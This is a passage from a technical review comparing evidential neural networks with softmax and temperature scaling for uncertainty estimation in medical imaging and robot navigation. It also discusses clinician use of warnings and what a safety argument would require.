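The stopping rule may explain the moderate confidence. Hasan and colleagues kept the version of each network with the highest validation accuracy. In the one seed they describe in detail, the evidential networks reached perfect validation accuracy in epoch 2 of 20, so the rule kept that version. The softmax version came from epoch 14. Evidence grows with training, so the evidential networks had little time to accumulate it. The KL penalty was also still at a small fraction of its full weight, which makes the comparison between networks with and without the penalty hard to interpret.

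Hasan and colleagues repeated the test for that seed with versions chosen by validation Brier score. For softmax under medium noise, this selected epoch 16 instead of epoch 14, which raised accuracy by 8 percentage points and cut ECE by 0.107. The accuracy gain is as large as the average accuracy gap between softmax and the penalised evidential network under noise. For the evidential network under medium stain changes, a later version was slightly more accurate, but its ECE was 0.037 higher and its error-detection AUROC was 0.078 lower.

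Hasan and colleagues ran 390 significance tests, one for each pair of methods, condition and measure, and found no significant differences. No test could have reached significance, because each compared two methods across only five seeds. If two methods are equally good, the probability that one or the other wins on all five seeds is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, which is above the usual limit of 0.05. With the correction they applied for running 390 tests, they would have needed at least 14 seeds to detect even a perfectly consistent difference. The lack of significant results is therefore no evidence that the methods are equivalent.

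They also did not apply temperature scaling to any method. The evidential network was underconfident by a nearly uniform amount on clean images, and a temperature below 1 corrects this kind of error well. But the same correction would have raised its confidence on noisy images, where it might have lost its advantage.

### Lung nodules, where evidential training sometimes wins

The results most favourable to evidential training come from CT scans of lung nodules. *Uncertainty-driven training for three-dimensional calibrated lung nodule classification* (Tripodi, De Rosis and Rezaeiravesh, 2026) tests seven backbones on two datasets and fits a temperature for every network. The ordinary networks use a focal loss, which gives easy examples less weight. The evidential networks use squared error with a KL penalty, and their training gives more weight to classes with high uncertainty and low accuracy.

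The table shows ECE. LIDC-IDRI contains 809 nodules that radiologists rated as clearly benign or clearly malignant. NoduleMNIST3D contains 1,633 low-resolution ones.

| Backbone | LIDC-IDRI raw, ordinary | LIDC-IDRI raw, evidential | LIDC-IDRI scaled, ordinary | LIDC-IDRI scaled, evidential | NoduleMNIST3D scaled, ordinary | NoduleMNIST3D scaled, evidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.087 | 0.089 | 0.061 | 0.060 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
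| DenseNet-169 | 0.118 | 0.046 | 0.056 | 0.027 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.128 | 0.130 | 0.087 | 0.075 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.160 | 0.065 | 0.083 | 0.065 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| EfficientNet | 0.099 | 0.256 | 0.058 | 0.201 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Swin Transformer | 0.072 | 0.112 | 0.039 | 0.143 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Vision Transformer | 0.061 | 0.096 | 0.044 | 0.080 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

On LIDC-IDRI, the evidential networks were better calibrated than the ordinary classifiers with the two DenseNets and two ResNets, even after scaling, though in one case by only 0.001. Their average advantage across these four backbones fell from 0.041 before scaling to 0.015 after. Evidential training was clearly worse with the other three backbones. On NoduleMNIST3D, it was better only with DenseNet-169. With the Vision Transformer, its AUROC for malignancy was 0.50, which is no better than chance.

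Evidential training also lowered the AUROC for malignancy on LIDC-IDRI with all seven backbones, by 0.03 to 0.07. On both datasets, a form of focal loss, rather than evidential training, ranked errors best. On LIDC-IDRI it was focal loss with an added calibration term (an average error-detection AUROC of 0.696), and on NoduleMNIST3D it was ordinary focal loss (0.697).

The LIDC-IDRI test set holds only about 120 nodules, so small differences in ECE mean little. A perfectly calibrated network that spread them over five bins of 24, with an 80% chance of being right in each, would still have an ECE of about 0.065 by chance, which is larger than most of the gaps between the methods. Tripodi and colleagues used a single data split and report no repeated seeds. They also tuned the evidential penalty separately for each backbone but kept the focal loss at fixed settings, which favours the evidential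 networks.

In networks that already used Monte Carlo dropout, temperature scaling reduced ECE by 56% for DenseNet-121 and 59% for ResNet-18. The paper's conclusion mistakenly attributes these reductions to dropout. Compared with an ordinary network that also had a fitted temperature, dropout reduced ECE by 15% and 51%, respectively.

Tripodi and colleagues reported that evidential networks were 40% to 85% faster at inference than ordinary ones with DenseNet and ResNet backbones. The evidential loss cannot explain this difference, because both kinds of network need a single pass through the same backbone. Hasan and colleagues measured 0.93 to 0.94 milliseconds per image for both softmax and evidential networks, and 18.9 milliseconds for dropout.

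### How much one temperature can do

Studies without an evidential network show why the ordinary baseline needs temperature scaling. In *Multimodal Skin Lesion Classification with Swin Transformer and Clinical Metadata Fusion* (2026), temperature scaling cut ECE from 5.18% to 0.91% on HAM10000, a public set of skin lesion images. In *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026), a study of brain tumour MRI, temperature scaling cut ECE from about 0.07 to between 0.016 and 0.020. Averaging 20 dropout passes without temperature scaling left ECE at 0.070 to 0.074.

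The brain tumour study also contradicts a common argument for evidential methods, that softmax leads to overconfidence. *Vision transformer-based uncertainty quantification for triaging skin lesions*, for example, uses this argument to justify its evidential layer. The brain tumour classifiers were underconfident, with an average fitted temperature of 0.62, so temperature scaling raised their confidence. Whether softmax is overconfident depends on the network, the loss and the data, and a small labelled set is enough to check.

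Temperature scaling can also compete with ensembles in segmentation. *The MYOSAIQ Challenge* (2026), a competition on outlining damaged heart muscle in MRI scans, found that a team using temperature scaling clearly beat teams using ensembles on an uncertainty score. The organisers' explanation is that most teams trained similar networks on the same small dataset, so the members of an ensemble rarely disagreed. Much of the uncertainty also came from unclear tissue boundaries, which disagreement between networks does not capture well.

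### Matched comparisons at a new hospital

A temperature fitted on one hospital's images may not help at another hospital. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) fitted temperatures for two networks on CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays, and tested the networks on another collection, MIMIC-CXR. The fitted temperatures were between 0.75 and 0.82 because the networks were underconfident on CheXpert. On MIMIC-CXR, scaling did not consistently lower ECE, and it raised the networks' confidence in their wrong answers. For example, a temperature of 0.75 raises the probability assigned to a wrong answer from 0.80 to about 0.86.

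This weakens the case for softmax with temperature scaling under shift, but it does not support evidential networks, which the study did not include. In histology, the study of tissue under a microscope, *Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning* (2026) also left out evidential networks. It trained networks on one of the CAMELYON collections of tissue slides and tested them on the other. The entropy of its ensemble still separated correct from wrong predictions, and did so better than dropout or a standard ensemble.

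For chest X-rays, the tutorial by Gheiji and colleagues compares evidential networks with the main alternatives on one backbone, DenseNet-121, before and after temperature scaling. It is a good template for a benchmark, and anyone can run the code on a free online service. But it uses a single set of children's X-rays, and it creates its unfamiliar images by rotating X-rays, brightening them or adding noise.

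In the matched studies, a softmax network with a fitted temperature usually equals or beats an evidential network on familiar images, in calibration and in ranking its errors. The lung nodule results are a weak exception for some backbones. On damaged or unfamiliar images, neither method is consistently better.

This conclusion applies to classification with small or medium-sized networks and the older evidential losses. No matched medical test with several seeds and equal calibration has covered Re-EDL, the ensemble-taught network of Shen and colleagues or other revised methods. A decisive study would train both kinds of network on data from one hospital, with at least ten seeds, and test them on data from another, using both u and softmax scores. It would also include diseases that are absent from the training data but resemble those in it, since fetal and lung scans are easy to tell from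 images of other organs. The OCT study by Araújo and colleagues comes closest to testing such similar diseases, and it found that softmax entropy did better than u.

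## What vehicles and clinicians do with the uncertainty

An uncertainty score prevents harm only if a planner or a doctor acts on it. A few groups have used evidential outputs in robots moving through real terrain. In medicine, almost all the evidence still comes from comparing warnings with labels after the fact.

### How a planner uses a warning

A planner is the software that chooses a vehicle's path and speed. One common type generates hundreds of candidate paths several times a second. It adds up penalties for each path, based on factors such as travel time and closeness to obstacles, and steers towards the paths with the lowest totals.

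The simplest way for a vehicle to use uncertainty is to add a penalty to routes that cross unfamiliar ground. Suppose the direct route takes 10 seconds but crosses an unfamiliar patch, while a detour takes 16. With a penalty of 8 seconds, the planner scores the direct route at 18 and takes the detour. With a penalty of 4, it scores the direct route at 14 and drives across the patch. By setting the penalty, the designer decides how much delay the vehicle will accept to avoid unfamiliar ground.

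A planner can also slow the vehicle down. Suppose a car starts braking half a second after a warning and slows by 6 metres per second every second. If perception flags an object 40 metres ahead, the car can stop in time if it is travelling at up to about 69 km/h. If fog cuts that distance to 20 metres, the maximum speed falls to about 46 km/h.

Handing control to a person takes time. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 280 metres in ten seconds, so a driver who needs that long to take over cannot help with an object 40 metres away. Handover is better suited to conditions that worsen gradually, such as thickening fog.

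### Avoiding unfamiliar terrain

In *EVORA*, Cai, Ancha and colleagues (2023) trained an evidential network to predict traction, the ratio of a robot's actual speed to its commanded speed. The network divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins and predicts a probability for each. Its total evidence is proportional to the density of the terrain's features in the training data, as in the segmentation method of Ancha and colleagues.

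The planner treats variable traction and unfamiliar terrain differently. For variable traction, it uses the average of the worst part of the predicted distribution. For example, a 6-metre patch of bushes might have a traction of 0.9 half the time and 0.1 the other half. At a commanded speed of 1 metre per second, a planner using the average traction of 0.5 would expect to cross in 12 seconds, but real crossings would take about 7 or 60 seconds. A planner that averages only the worst 40% of outcomes would expect 60 seconds and prefer a 20-second detour.

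Traction predictions are unreliable on unfamiliar terrain, so the planner penalizes any path through it. In the outdoor test, terrain counted as unfamiliar if its feature density was lower than that of any training terrain.

Cai and colleagues first tested this in simulation, training on data from one forest and testing on a model of another. They ran two routes ten times each at every threshold. The success rate improved by up to 30% as the planner avoided more unfamiliar terrain, but trips took longer. Adding a penalty gave about the same success rate as assuming zero traction, with shorter trips.

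They then used Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. They trained on data from five minutes of walking and tested in an area with much taller vegetation. The robot made three round trips, or six trials. Without the penalty it was more likely to get stuck, and people had to steer it out by remote control. With the penalty it needed no help and reached the goal faster. Cai and colleagues do not report how many times people intervened, and six trials between one pair of points are too few to estimate a failure rate.

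The study compared the planner with the same planner without the penalty, not with an ensemble or another way of detecting unfamiliar terrain. The result supports avoiding such terrain but does not show that evidential training is the best way to recognise it. A separate indoor test with a small radio-controlled car measured only how each method handled variable traction. Each method ran five two-lap races. The cautious planner finished every race, while planning with average or ideal traction led to more collisions.

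The warning also depends on an earlier network that labels the terrain. If that network labels a pond as grass, the traction network receives a familiar terrain label and may report high evidence. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their system may fail when lighting or seasons make the surroundings look too different from the training data.

### Leaving uncertain points out of a map

A vehicle can also keep doubtful predictions from reaching the planner. *Evidential Semantic Mapping in Off-road Environments with Uncertainty-aware Bayesian Kernel Inference* (Kim, Seo and Min, 2024) does this for maps that assign a terrain class to each small cell. An evidential network labels the camera image, and the software transfers the labels to lidar points. It then discards the most uncertain points (30% of the points in the group's own off-road data) and adds the rest to the map.

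Each remaining point also influences the cells around it, and more confident points influence cells farther away. With the settings for the off-road data, a point with u = 0.05 influences cells up to 0.70 metres away, while one with u = 0.5 influences cells up to 0.18 metres away.

Kim and colleagues tested the maps on recorded drives, so their results don't cover driving failures. The table shows mean IoU in percent on their own off-road recordings, with segmentation networks trained on different data. S-BKI does not use uncertainty, and SEE-CSOM accounts for conflicting labels within a cell.

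| Training data | S-BKI | SEE-CSOM | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own off-road data | 61.9 | 64.4 | 67.8 |
| Part of that data | 57.7 | 59.2 | 61.0 |
| RUGD | 39.4 | 42.1 | 42.0 |
| RELLIS-3D | 22.0 | 21.6 | 21.8 |

The advantage was largest on familiar terrain and disappeared for the network trained on RELLIS-3D, which made the most mistakes. One likely reason is that the filter always removes the same share of points. If most labels are wrong, removing 30% of them still leaves many errors.

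Discarding uncertain points can also remove a warning that a planner needs. When Kim and colleagues used the filter without adjusting each point's reach, mean IoU rose from 63.4% to 68.9%, but the share of test points that the map covered fell from 99.9% to 95.4%. Adjusting the reach restored coverage to 98.2%, partly because confident points filled more of the gaps. But if an unknown object lies in a field, its points may be the most uncertain in the scan. The software would discard them, and confident grass points nearby could fill the same cells, so the planner's map would show grass where the network's predictions were uncertain.

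### Following waypoints on stairs

*ELLIPSE* (Dong, Chung and colleagues, 2026) used a related method, deep evidential regression, to guide the Spot robot up and down staircases. From a lidar scan, the network predicts five points for the robot to walk through, half a metre apart. Around each point it predicts an ellipse that should contain the path a human operator would choose.

ELLIPSE was trained on 21 staircases and tested on four others, each seven or ten floors high. It needed one manual intervention across all four. BEVFusion, a common network that combines cameras and lidar, needed eight, but it made only about four predictions per second, while ELLIPSE made more than ten. A version of ELLIPSE trained without artificially shifted viewpoints also needed eight interventions.

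Interventions fell from eight to one because the shifted viewpoints taught the network to return to the middle of the stairs after drifting. The planner did not use the ellipses in any of these runs, so the reduction did not come from acting on uncertainty.

Dong and colleagues also used two of the test staircases to size the ellipses so that 90% would contain the operator's path, then measured coverage on the other two. The table shows the range across the five points, from runs in which the robot steered itself.

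| Shifted viewpoints used for | Ellipses containing the operator's path | Area of ellipse (m²) |
|---|---|---|
| Training and adjustment | 84–92% | 0.10–0.88 |
| Adjustment only | 73–91% | 0.22–1.52 |
| Neither | 49–73% | 0.06–0.69 |

Without shifted viewpoints, ellipses meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so only about half to three quarters of the time on unfamiliar stairs. This test of a warning on real hardware shows that adjusting the uncertainty on clean data from other staircases was not enough.

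A different planner did use the ellipses. It keeps the robot close to points with low uncertainty, including those from the last few predictions, and lets it stray from uncertain ones. With the published settings, straying 0.2 metres from a point adds a penalty of 4 units if the ellipse has a half-width of 0.1 metres, but only 0.01 if the half-width is 0.4 metres. Dong and colleagues compared this planner with simpler ones only through example runs, because almost all runs succeeded. In one example, the network trained without shifted viewpoints still led the robot into a handrail, because it assigned low uncertainty to wrong points.

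The two robots that acted on uncertainty responded in opposite ways. EVORA's planner avoids a place it is uncertain about, while ELLIPSE's planner follows an uncertain instruction less strictly. Following an instruction less strictly is safe only if something else, such as an earlier confident prediction, still guides the robot. Both robots walked at 1 metre per second or less with people nearby to help, advantages that a car travelling at 100 km/h lacks.

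### What clinicians have seen

Three searches of the medical research index PubMed found no study in which clinicians saw evidential uncertainty while making decisions, so they gave no direct evidence that evidential warnings improve diagnoses, or that doctors ignore them because there are too many. The retinal studies compared networks with doctors or assumed that a doctor would read the flagged images, but did not test what happened after an image was flagged.

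Doctors want some warning when software is uncertain. A radiologist interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained, "The software will never say that it doesn't know." But *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* reports that clinicians often struggle to interpret information about uncertainty and may ignore it. It also argues that ambiguous images and gaps in a network's training call for different responses. A doctor may have to accept that a tumour's edge is unclear, whereas a disease missing from the training data is a reason to consult an expert or not automate the decision. A map of u would not make it easier to choose between these responses, because u is often high both where labels conflict and where training data are missing.

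The closest reader study, *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, used a non-evidential certainty score for suspicious findings on mammograms. Radiologists saw a heatmap, then the model's prediction with its certainty. The study could not separate the effect of the certainty score from that of the heatmap. The aids always appeared in this order, so some radiologists may have waited for the prediction before changing their minds. The score was also uncalibrated and did not cover unfamiliar inputs, which u is mainly proposed to flag.

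*Multimodal Artificial Intelligence for the Clinical Assessment of Otitis Media*, a review of tools for diagnosing ear infections, describes another reader study, in which ten medical residents classified 71 images of eardrums. Their accuracy rose from 82.9% to 90.0% after they saw a model's prediction. The study did not cover treatment or patient outcomes, and testing a prediction alone reveals little about referral. The review recommends recording how often a system is uncertain, how clinicians respond, and which errors the system introduces.

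A worked example shows why these responses matter. Suppose a network reads 1,000 images and refers 100, 30 of which it has misread. It also makes 9 errors among the other 900. Published scores would usually report the 1% error rate on those 900 images. Suppose also that doctors misread 10% of the images they review:

- If doctors read every referred image, 10 errors remain among them, for a total of 19.
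- If they skip half of the referrals and accept the network's answer, about 20 errors remain among them, for a total of 29.
- If no one acts on the warnings, there are 39 errors.

The network and its published score are the same in all three cases. If doctors see too many unnecessary referrals and learn that most flagged images are fine, as they were in UIOS's internal test, a clinic's errors could rise from 19 towards 39.

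### Is any of it ready for clinics?

Wang and colleagues write that UIOS, their retinal system, should be "adequate and ready for clinical implementation" because it identifies eight conditions and flags other abnormalities, whereas earlier systems could only separate normal from abnormal images. That reason concerns the system's capabilities and is not evidence from a clinic. They also list remaining problems, including the extra work from unnecessary referrals and the need for tests on more datasets.

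UIOS also assigns each image to one main category. A patient with both glaucoma and diabetic retinopathy could therefore receive a confident diagnosis of only one, and because the uncertainty is low, the image would not be referred to a doctor who might notice the other.

Hasan and colleagues set much stricter conditions for clinical use in their blood-smear study. They point out that excluding a prediction from a score doesn't mean that a patient was referred or that a clinician corrected the error. Before anyone uses such a system, they want its threshold chosen independently of the external test results, and the error rate and share of accepted images measured under the changes a clinic can expect. A clinic must also consider how many referrals it can handle and which errors are most harmful.

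UIOS meets one of these demands because its threshold came from validation images. But the study did not measure whether a clinic could cope with the higher referral and error rates on early or ambiguous cases. This evidence supports Hasan and colleagues' caution more than the claim that the system is ready.

They also ask for validation by patient. Like the ultrasound collections of Song and colleagues, their training collection lacks patient identifiers, so its validation scores may be too high for the same reason. Counting by patient matters for referral too. If each patient has ten images, and each image has an independent 10% chance of being flagged, about 65% of patients will have at least one flagged image. A referral rate of 10% per image could therefore mean that doctors have to review most patients.

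Medical imaging models in general are rarely tested outside their original data. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (Brak, Kaymakcioglu and colleagues, 2026) examined 213 studies published between 2018 and March 2026, of which only 40 (18.8%) tested their model on an independent dataset. Most of those used another public collection, such as a different year of the BraTS competition, and tests at several independent hospitals were rare.

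None of the 213 studies that Brak and colleagues reviewed reported, in a form they could extract, how much performance fell with added noise, lower resolution or a change of scanner or hospital. The review covered machine learning in general, so it does not measure how often researchers test evidential networks. But warnings are harder to validate than diagnoses, because researchers need enough errors as well as enough images, so external tests of warnings are probably even rarer.

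### Use in commercial products

None of these studies documents an evidential network in routine use in a commercial vehicle or a medical device cleared by a regulator. The systems are prototypes tested on recorded data or in short trials. Dong and colleagues did the work on ELLIPSE at FieldAI, a robotics company, but their paper describes an experiment, not a product.

Commercial products may use evidential methods even if no research paper reports it. Company safety reports and regulators' device lists are better places to check, although they may not name a product's uncertainty method. *Neural Computing Advancements in Cardiac Imaging*, a review, reports that clinical workflows still make limited use of uncertainty-aware models. That statement covers all such models, not only evidential ones.

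### What a safety argument would need

A safety argument uses evidence to show that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. A high AUROC is not enough evidence, because it does not measure performance at any particular threshold.

The argument needs an upper limit on the miss rate, the share of dangerous cases with no warning, under specified conditions. Developers can test a condition such as "unknown objects at least 20 centimetres high, on a motorway, in daylight and dry weather", but not one as broad as "unfamiliar inputs". If a system flags all 3,000 independent test objects, developers can say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than about one in 1,000 under the tested conditions. A hundred video frames of the same mattress count roughly as one object. Developers would need separate evidence for night, fog and rain, unless they restrict the vehicle to dry daylight.

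The acceptable miss rate depends on how often the danger occurs. If a fleet meets an unknown obstacle once every 10,000 kilometres and the warning misses 5% of them, it will miss one every 200,000 kilometres. Over 100 million kilometres a year, that would be 500 misses. Other sensors might catch some of these, but engineers can count on them in a safety argument only if they do not fail in the same conditions as the evidential network.

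Developers also need to monitor the system after release, because cameras, scanners, roads and patients change. *Artificial intelligence in oncology* suggests watching for groups of patients for whom the model's uncertainty stays high, because the training data may represent them poorly. It also warns that models can be overconfident about rare patients, so low uncertainty for a group does not prove that the system works for it.

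Monitoring uncertainty alone would therefore miss the most dangerous failures. A clinic would quickly notice if a new scanner raised the referral rate from 10% to 48%, as in the OCT study, but it would miss a rise in errors among the automatic reports unless doctors checked a random sample of them. If doctors reread 100 of these reports a month, they would find one or two errors at an error rate of 1.4% and about seven at 7.3%.

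The last requirement is a fallback that works when the warning appears. *Artificial intelligence in oncology* proposes escalation steps that a hospital defines in advance, such as review by a senior clinician or further tests. These help only if the clinician has the time and information to do better than the network. For a robot on a staircase, stopping and calling for help may be enough. A car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new hazard, so it may have to slow down, steer a wider path around the object or pull over somewhere safe. Its sensors must still work well enough for that manoeuvre in the conditions that triggered the warning.
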